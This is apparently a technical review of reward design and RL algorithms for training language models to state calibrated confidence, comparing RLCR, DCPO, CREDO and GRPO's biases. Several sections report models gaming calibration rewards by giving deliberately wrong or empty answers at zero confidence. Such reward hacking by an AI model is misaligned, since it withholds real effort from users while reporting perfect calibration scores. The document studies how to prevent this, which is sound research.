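Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect the weather, a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts. It therefore has partial control over p(1 − p), the expected Brier penalty when its stated confidence matches its probability p of being right. A model with a 40% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.24 if it gives its best answer and states 40% confidence. If it instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, the penalty is 0 because the answer is certain to be wrong.

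A model rewarded only for accurate confidence can learn to give wrong answers and report no confidence in them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that RLVR had trained to answer 63% of a set of factual questions correctly, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.

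Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, got the same result with both the Brier and the logarithmic score. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of questions. With either score, the model answered at most 0.03% of the questions in each set correctly.

Applying the reward only to the text after the answer can prevent the collapse, because training then does not change how the model answers. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the model's confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

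### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' own method is *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), which adds a point for a correct answer. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If a model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. If that chance is 40%, the expected reward is 0.16, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

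On hard questions, RLCR gives a weaker incentive to be right than RLVR, where the expected reward is p, the chance of a right answer. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward under RLCR and 0.05 under RLVR. Raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875 under RLCR and again 0.05 under RLVR.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. After answering, the model wrote about what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. In a second experiment, they trained the same starting model on 15,000 maths problems. They tested each version on its training subject and on five or six other sets of questions.

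| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
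| Starting model, maths | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR on maths | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR and a separate judge | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR on maths | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The separate judge is a second 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. RLCR takes less compute than this arrangement and did better on HotpotQA and on unfamiliar subjects, but the judge was better at telling right maths answers from wrong ones.

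On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Discrimination improved less. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.235 by giving every answer a confidence of 62.1%, its overall accuracy. Most of the improvement over RLVR's 0.37 therefore came from removing overconfidence.

RLCR's calibration was much worse outside the training subject, where its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That was still less than half the RLVR model's error, and it was an improvement on the starting model, whereas RLVR made calibration worse. Averages across subjects can hide good scores that are coincidental. The RLVR model nearly always reported confidence between 85% and 100%, so it looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions because it got about 90% of them right.

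Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in rival answers was consistent. If only one answer can be right, a model's average confidences in its different answers to a question should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar subjects, which means it was too confident in contradictory answers there.

Both the reward and the written analysis contributed to the improvement, but the reward mattered more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

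The benefit varies between models. With OLMo-2-7B, another open model, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after RLVR, so RLCR left a substantial error even on the training subject.

Briefly fine-tuning the model on 500 written analyses before RLCR raised its AUROC on maths to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

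Later methods keep the reward but change what the model estimates. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Which rewards a model can game

Adding a point for correctness does not always prevent deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards do. They considered rewards of f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one, where f and g can be any smooth functions.

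Honest reporting must first be the best policy whatever the model's true chance. This requires

$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c}=-\frac{g'(c)}{c}\ge 0$$

where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two rewards change as confidence rises. At a confidence of 40%, a small increase must add 60 units to the reward for being right for every 40 it takes from the reward for being wrong. A model whose true chance is 40% then gains 0.4 × 60 and loses 0.6 × 40, which cancel out. A model with a better chance gains by raising its confidence, and one with a worse chance gains by lowering it.

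Effort must also pay. For an honest model, the expected reward changes with its chance of being right at the rate f(c) − g(c). This difference is smallest at zero confidence, because f rises with confidence and g falls. It is therefore enough to check that

$$f(0)\ge g(0)$$

In words, a right answer given with no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with no confidence.

If the Brier penalty has weight k, an answer given with 0% confidence earns f(0) = 1 − k when it is right and g(0) = 0 when it is wrong, so the reward is safe only when k is at most 1. At a weight of 2, a model that has a 40% chance of being right and honestly reports 40% earns 1 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.28 when it is right and −2 × 0.16 = −0.32 when it is wrong. Its expected reward is 0.4 × 0.28 − 0.6 × 0.32 = −0.08, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose, report 0% confidence and earn 0.

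| True chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | Correctness and log score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberate error at zero confidence scores 0 in every column, so it beats a real attempt wherever the entry is negative. The entry is negative when the chance of a correct answer is below 50% at weight 2, or below about 65% with the logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues had already proved that no fixed reward for correctness removes this incentive under the logarithmic score, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

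They demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic reward, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. On HotpotQA, however, the model with the logarithmic reward reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of resorting to invalid answers.

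Tan and colleagues found such behaviour on realistic questions. They used a modified HotpotQA in which easy questions keep both of the sources needed to answer them, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward | Accuracy, hard questions | Accuracy, all questions | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
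| Correctness only | 21.0% | 42.0% | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 20.3% | 41.7% | 0.747 | 0.204 | 0.064 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.890 | 0.119 | 0.041 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.968 | 0.042 | 0.024 |

At weight 2, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions but only from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy ones. The theory predicts this difference, because giving up raises the expected reward only on questions the model is likely to get wrong. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

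Every calibration measure in the table improves as the model seriously attempts fewer questions. Accurate confidence is easy to assign to an answer given without a serious attempt, because such an answer is almost certainly wrong. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC, Brier score and ECE would therefore choose the model that answers 9.5% of questions correctly. The average RLCR reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, instead falls from 0.213 at weight 1 to 0.168 at weight 2 and 0.054 with the logarithmic score.

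A model may not give up even when it has an incentive to. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy at weight 2 fell to 0.02%. On the hard part of another maths set, BigMath, it was 31.9%, almost the same as with a reward for correctness alone, although giving up would often have earned more reward there too. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differed. One possible reason is that the model started with only 16% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 25% on BigMath, so early in training giving up earned more reward on a larger share of the DeepMath problems.

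The logarithmic score becomes safe if its weight is small and confidence cannot reach zero. The lowest confidence in these experiments was about 0.5%. With a weight of about 0.19, giving up was no longer advantageous at any permitted confidence level, and accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was 41.9%.

### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Many rewards satisfy Tan and colleagues' conditions. Under all of them, a model maximises its expected reward by reporting its honest confidence, but they differ in how much they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR's reward penalises both equally. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.04 in expected reward if it reports either 50% or 90% instead of 70%.

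Another safe reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The same model loses 0.05 in expected reward by reporting 50% confidence and 0.13 by reporting 90%, so a model that is unsure of its chances of being right does better to err on the low side.

Tan and colleagues arranged eight rewards on a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident. Correctness alone is at the overconfident end because it does not penalise overconfidence, RLCR's reward is in the middle, and the asymmetrical reward just described is at the underconfident end. A model that knew its exact chance of being correct would report the same number under every reward except correctness alone, so the differences among the other seven matter only when training leaves some error in the estimate.

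The predicted trend appeared, but unevenly. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points when the reward was for correctness alone, by 18 with the next reward on the spectrum, by 2 with RLCR's reward, and by less than 1 with the reward at the underconfident end. On the original HotpotQA, the model was overconfident under every reward, by 33 points with correctness alone and by 11 at the underconfident end. A reward that leans towards underconfidence can therefore reduce overconfidence without removing it.

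### The threshold rule

A developer can also reward a model for deciding when to answer. As explained in the previous section, a penalty for errors sets the confidence above which guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. To set this threshold at t, the developer gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

Training with one fixed threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tried a similar scheme that gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The resulting model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of the model trained with RLCR.

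In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew a random threshold for each training question and told the model what it was. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It even declined questions at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence c and applied the thresholds afterwards. For each threshold, they counted the model as answering if c was at least t and as abstaining otherwise. They also rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the break-even point at t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

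$$\int_0^c 1\,dt+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=2c-c^2=1-(1-c)^2$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$\int_0^c(-1)\,dt+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=-c^2$$

These are exactly the rewards that RLCR uses. A proper scoring rule can therefore be seen as an average over many users, each with a different tolerance for errors.

This also explains why a model gains nothing by making a deliberate error. Stating a confidence of 0 amounts to abstaining for every user, which earns 0 on the original scale. An honest model with a 40% chance of being right abstains for users whose threshold is above 40% and answers for the rest, where its expected score is at least as high as if it abstained.

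Tan and colleagues proved that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from constants that are at least as large for a right answer as for a wrong one. On the original scale, weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives RLCR's reward. Equal weights give the reward at the underconfident end of their spectrum. The penalty t/(1 − t) becomes very large as t approaches 1, so equal weights penalise confident errors heavily.

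Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with the averaged reward. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.877 for a version trained on correctness alone. A smoothed form of ECE, which doesn't require choosing groups, fell from 0.223 to 0.032. Accuracy was also higher, at 75.5% compared with 70.5%.

They then tested the model on SimpleQA's factual questions without further training and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so the model had become better at recognising which answers it got right. But only 5.8% of its answers were right, and its smoothed ECE was still 0.459. Its Brier score was 0.341, whereas reporting 5.8% confidence for every answer would have given a better score of 0.055.

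### What the guarantees assume

The proofs treat an answer as right when the checker accepts it. If a model has a 40% chance of being right and the checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of wrong ones, the model gets the most reward by reporting 46%, so it learns to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers because checking errors had made training unstable. On HotpotQA they required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong.

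Each answer must also be either right or wrong, so the theory does not yet cover partial credit. Tan and colleagues also ask whether a model should say "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with almost none when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, but the theory does not settle this. Some of the "Unknown" replies that they treat as gaming might be what a user wants.

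A reward for the final answer does not guarantee accurate confidence in the steps that led to it. Wu and colleagues had a model state its confidence in each step of a solution, and the reward treated the product of these numbers as the model's confidence in the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be about right for a doubtful solution even if 80% is far too high for the faulty steps. Using the lowest step confidence instead gave the model an incentive to identify the weakest step, and raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.741 to 0.788.

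Finally, the proofs describe the policy with the highest possible reward, which training may not reach. That policy would be calibrated on both hard and easy problems. Tan and colleagues' model, trained with RLCR's reward, was overconfident by 19 points on hard BigMath problems and underconfident by 9 points on easy ones, although it was overconfident by only 2 points on average across BigMath.

Accuracy can fall even when a reward gives no incentive for deliberate errors. Across the four sets of questions, the same model was between 0.3 and 1.8 points less accurate when trained with RLCR's reward than when trained on correctness alone. The reward at the underconfident end of the spectrum also gives no such incentive in theory, but on DeepMath it reduced accuracy from 42.4% to 26.4%. Researchers disagree about how much rewards for calibration reduce accuracy in general.

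## How the learning algorithm can distort confidence

A reward determines which policy would earn the most, but training has to reach that policy through many small updates. The rule for computing those updates can make a model overconfident even when the reward favours accurate confidence. This rule may also help explain why researchers disagree about how much calibration training reduces accuracy.

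### Predicting chance outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a fault of this kind in GRPO. They trained models to predict events that depend partly on chance, such as the result of a biological experiment. For each question, the model gives a probability q that the answer is yes. The training data record the outcome but not the true probability. The reward is ln q if the answer turns out to be yes and ln(1 − q) if it is no. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model's average reward is highest when it reports the true probability. The model cannot gain from deliberate errors because it cannot influence the event.

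GRPO samples a group of predictions for the same question and compares their rewards r. It gives each prediction an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes predictions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation keeps updates a similar size across questions.

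The division causes a problem because every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome. Suppose the true chance of yes is 70%, half the group predicts 80%, and the other half predicts 90%.

| Outcome | Reward for 80% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.06 | +1 |
| No (30% of the time) | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.35 | −1 |
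| Average | −0.64 | −0.76 | −0.06 | +0.40 |

The 90% prediction is further from the truth and has the lower average reward. Training correctly makes it less likely without the division, but makes it more likely with the division. This is because the 90% prediction scores higher than the 80% one more often than not, but by much less than it falls short when it scores lower, and the division removes the size of the difference. The same is true of any two predictions, so training favours the higher one whenever yes is the more likely outcome.

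For larger groups with many different predictions, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the average advantage of a prediction q:

$$E[A]\approx\frac{p\,\bigl(r(q,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(q,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0}$$

Here p is the true chance of yes, and r(q,1) and r(q,0) are the rewards for q when the answer is yes and when it is no, respectively. The group's rewards have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ when the answer is yes, and mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ when it is no. Without the two σ terms, the formula gives the correct advantage.

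When predictions are spread evenly between 1% and 99%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division does little harm. The further predictions move above 50%, the more σ₀ exceeds σ₁ and the more the penalty for overconfidence shrinks. In a group split between 80% and 90%, σ₀ is about 6 times σ₁, and in a group split between 98% and 99%, it is about 68 times σ₁.

Replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score would not solve the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for a Brier reward and found a similar bias, although they did not train a model with that reward. In the two-prediction example, the advantages after division are again +1 and −1.

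### The results with and without the division

The researchers first used a very simple model and 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of yes answers, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the model chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. They compared GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division, RLOO, and PPO. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, while PPO compares it with a second network's prediction of the reward.

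They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on data from a large experiment on human cells. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes they had kept out of training.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE, gene data | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
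| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO learned to report 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every other category. The true rates above 50% average about 75%, which explains an ECE of about 0.24. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so it was the same for all four algorithms, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this overconfidence.

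Removing the division fixed the problem in both experiments. The researchers also tested *clipping*, which limits how far one round of updates can change the model, and found that it did not affect calibration.

The comparison on gene data probably exaggerates the overconfidence a careful engineer would see with GRPO. The researchers evaluated all four algorithms at the point in training where the three other than GRPO had their best validation reward. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier, so an engineer watching it would have stopped sooner and kept a less overconfident model.

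### From chance events to a model's own answers

A group of answers to a maths problem usually differs from a group of predictions about one event because it can contain both right and wrong answers. In a large mixed group, the standard deviation is about the same each time, so dividing by it mostly rescales the whole update.

The fault can return when all the answers in a group agree. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a given question, and is right on 70% of a set of questions that it cannot distinguish by difficulty. Each group is then entirely right or entirely wrong, as if the answer depended on a chance event with a probability of 70%. The formula implies that GRPO would push the model's confidence towards 100%. Training for correct answers tends to make a model's answers less varied, so such groups should become more common as training continues. Bereket and Leskovec tested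 only chance events, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

If the reward gives a model no incentive to report accurate confidence, removing the division cannot add one. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained maths models with GRPO without the division, using a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy rose during training, but token confidence became worse at ranking right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.

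They explain the decline by showing that GRPO's update increases the right solution's lead in average log-probability, summed over every pair of a right and a wrong solution. For example, if training changes the leads in two pairs from 1 and 0.1 to 3 and −0.1, the total rises from 1.1 to 2.9, but the second pair is now in the wrong order. GRPO can therefore improve its objective while the ranking gets worse.

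Their alternative, CAPO, makes the largest updates for pairs of solutions ranked in the wrong order and small ones for pairs that are already well separated. It also ignores right solutions that the starting model gave a very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong solutions that it gave a very high probability, since these may contain only a small slip. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO, and accuracy was at least as high with CAPO. CAPO improves only the ranking of solutions to the same problem, so an engineer would still have to convert the scores into probabilities.

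### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues propose a more general cause of distorted confidence. The *gradient* of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to a model's weights raises it fastest. They argue that, when a model is overconfident, the gradient of accuracy points against the direction that lowers calibration error fastest.

Their proof concerns a single question. Each possible solution y has a correctness R(y), which is 1 or 0, and a confidence φ(y) between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy and confidence on the question are the averages of R and φ over the solutions it might write. The proof makes three assumptions:

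- Average confidence is higher than accuracy.
- Right solutions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.
- The calibration loss ℓ increases as average confidence c rises further above accuracy.

The agreement between the two directions is then

$$\langle\nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}},\nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)<0$$

The left side is an inner product, which is positive when two directions point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. J_acc is accuracy and J_cal is the negative of the calibration loss, so the aim is to raise both. The third assumption makes the derivative positive, and the second makes the covariance positive. Training for accuracy moves probability from wrong solutions to right ones, which have higher confidence, so average confidence rises when it should fall.

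This calculation leaves out part of the effect because it treats accuracy as fixed, when accuracy is also rising. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and it is 90% confident in the correct ones and 70% confident in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 82%, which is 22 points too high. If training raises the share of correct solutions to 70%, average confidence rises to 84%, but the gap shrinks to 14 points. The gap cannot widen in this setting, because moving ten points of probability from wrong solutions to correct ones adds ten points to accuracy and at most ten to average confidence.

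The result therefore shows that raising accuracy conflicts with lowering confidence towards a fixed target, but not that training for accuracy must make calibration worse. The overconfidence that RLVR produces in practice must come from changes in quantities that the proof holds constant, such as a rise in the confidence of each solution.

Accuracy and calibration can conflict at one point in training without conflicting at the end. Under RLCR's combined reward, the best policy is both as accurate as possible and well calibrated. A model that states its confidence can also improve calibration at any stage by giving the same solutions with lower stated confidence. A conflict during training could still slow it down or leave it at a worse policy, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

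### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

RLCR gives one reward to a whole response, so the reward for a solution depends partly on the confidence stated after it. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence but only 0.51 at 30%, even if the reasoning is identical. Ma and colleagues designed *decoupled calibration policy optimisation* (DCPO) to train the solution and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness determines the updates to the tokens before the marker, and a separate confidence reward determines the updates to the tokens after it.

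The confidence reward uses the group of responses that GRPO already samples. A single right or wrong mark is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of success, while the success rate over eight attempts has one eighth of the variance. The target for each response is halfway between the group's success rate and its own correctness (1 or 0). If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the target.

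The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks. The last three rows each change one part of DCPO.

| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO with only the group's success rate as target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO with only each answer's correctness as target | 58.7% | 0.138 |

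DCPO matched the 60.4% accuracy that GRPO reached when the prompt did not ask for a confidence estimate. RLCR had already achieved most of the improvement in calibration, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was 4.3 points of accuracy. Separating the updates seems to matter, since accuracy fell by 3.5 points when they were not separated.

However, Tan and colleagues point out that the distance penalty is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time but cannot tell which of its solutions are right. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for right solutions and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 70% and 0.15 if it reports 85%, so DCPO rewards overconfidence in this case. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, the penalty is lowest when it reports 15%. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence under separate training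 equals the success rate, but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule. Squaring the distance would satisfy that assumption and make 70% the best report in the first example.

### Reading confidence instead of sampling it

RLCR and DCPO both have the model write its confidence as text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes confidence harder to train, whatever the reward.

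Random variation in a model's stated confidence adds to its error. If a model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half in the same situation, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70%. It can avoid this extra error by always writing the same number in that situation. In practice, models trained this way used only a few numbers for nearly everything, so right and wrong answers often shared the same confidence. On code problems, DCPO gave its highest confidence value to half of all answers.

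The other drawback is a weaker training signal. The reward for a written "90%" measures how good that number was, but not how much better 89% would have been, so the algorithm has to sample other numbers and compare their rewards.

The researchers' own method, CREDO, avoids sampling. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary, H for high confidence and L for low, and read the probabilities π that the model gives them after its answer:

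$$c=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}$$

This number changes smoothly with the weights, so training can directly calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the squared distance between c and its target. GRPO still trains the answer, but its division by the standard deviation no longer distorts the main training signal for confidence.

CREDO uses the same halfway target as DCPO, with a squared penalty, which introduces a different bias. If the model can tell that one solution is better than its usual attempts, the target pulls the estimate towards the model's average success rate on that problem. Suppose the model solves a problem 50% of the time but can tell that a particular solution has a 90% chance of being right. With groups of eight, the expected penalty is lowest when c is 72.5%. Fan and colleagues derive this bias and accept it in exchange for less noisy targets.

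CREDO also uses confidence to train the answers, giving more weight to surprising results, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success. The researchers trained each method three times on Qwen3-8B with different random seeds and averaged the results over seven maths sets or four code sets.

| Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, code | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
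| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

These results confirm that DCPO is more accurate than RLCR, by 4.0 points on maths, but not its advantage in calibration, since its ECE on maths was slightly worse than GRPO's. The two studies used different prompts and learning rates, and Fan and colleagues allowed much longer solutions, so it is unclear why their results differ. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than competing ones, which may have favoured DCPO in one study and CREDO in the other.

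Further tests with a single seed suggest that CREDO needs both the special tokens and the direct training. When the researchers kept the tokens but trained them through a reward, ECE on maths rose from 0.094 to 0.262 and AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.869. When they kept the direct training but calculated confidence from the probabilities of the digits in a written number, ECE rose to 0.251 and AUROC fell to 0.671. They also trained a separate predictor on top of an ordinary GRPO model, without letting confidence influence the answers. On maths, its ECE of 0.106 and AUROC of 0.902 were close to CREDO's, but on code its ECE was 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052. On maths, at least, a developer can therefore get most of the calibration benefit without changing how the model learns to answer.

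CREDO also stayed fairly well calibrated on a different kind of task. The version trained on maths had an ECE of 0.138 on code, compared with 0.228 for RLCR and 0.330 for DCPO.

### How much accuracy does calibration training cost?

The four studies that compared RLCR's reward with a reward for correctness alone found different costs.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Algorithm | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR's reward |
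|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Modified HotpotQA | Modified GRPO | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | BigMath | Modified GRPO | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | GRPO without division | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Modified HotpotQA | GRPO without division | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR (maths) | GRPO | 60.4% | 56.5% |
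| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR (maths) | GRPO | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepCoder (code) | GRPO | 58.1% | 55.3% |

Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under their safe rewards as "largely similar" to accuracy under correctness-only training, but Ma and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Their figure of 4.3 points is the accuracy gap between RLCR and DCPO. RLCR was 3.9 points behind GRPO, but only 0.9 points behind when the GRPO model also had to state its confidence. The GRPO model had not been trained to state its confidence, which may have put it at a disadvantage. On the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR averaged 59.8% and DCPO 64.5%, so the gap between them is not limited to one model.

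The choice of test problems explains part of the disagreement. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2% on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. The gap came from small sets of competition problems, which count as much as MATH-500 in the average. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, RLCR was 0.7 points behind GRPO on MATH-500 but 6.9 points behind on the 2025 AIME.

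RLCR's reward should cause a larger loss on hard problems, because it rises less than a plain correctness reward does when a small chance of success improves. The BigMath results of Tan and colleagues show a weaker version of the same pattern, with a loss of 0.1 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation may explain more of it. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, and half state 90% confidence and half 95%. Their RLCR rewards are 0.99 and 0.9975. Without the division, the advantages are about −0.004 and +0.004, so the update is tiny. With it, they are −1 and +1, as large as in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong. RLCR applies these advantages to every token, so training discourages the reasoning in the four correct solutions that stated 90%, because of a five-percentage-point difference in confidence. A reward for correctness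 alone would produce no update for this group.

This explanation fits the results. The downsides were larger in the two studies that used standard GRPO, and DCPO avoided them by not applying confidence rewards to the reasoning. But those two studies also used different models and harder tests, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. A direct test would be to train RLCR with and without the division on the same model and problems.

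Calibration training does not seem to inevitably reduce accuracy. DCPO roughly matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy on maths in both studies, and CREDO exceeded it by 4.6 points. Much of CREDO's gain came from giving extra weight to surprising results. In a single run, removing that weighting lowered its maths accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%, close to GRPO's 71.7%.

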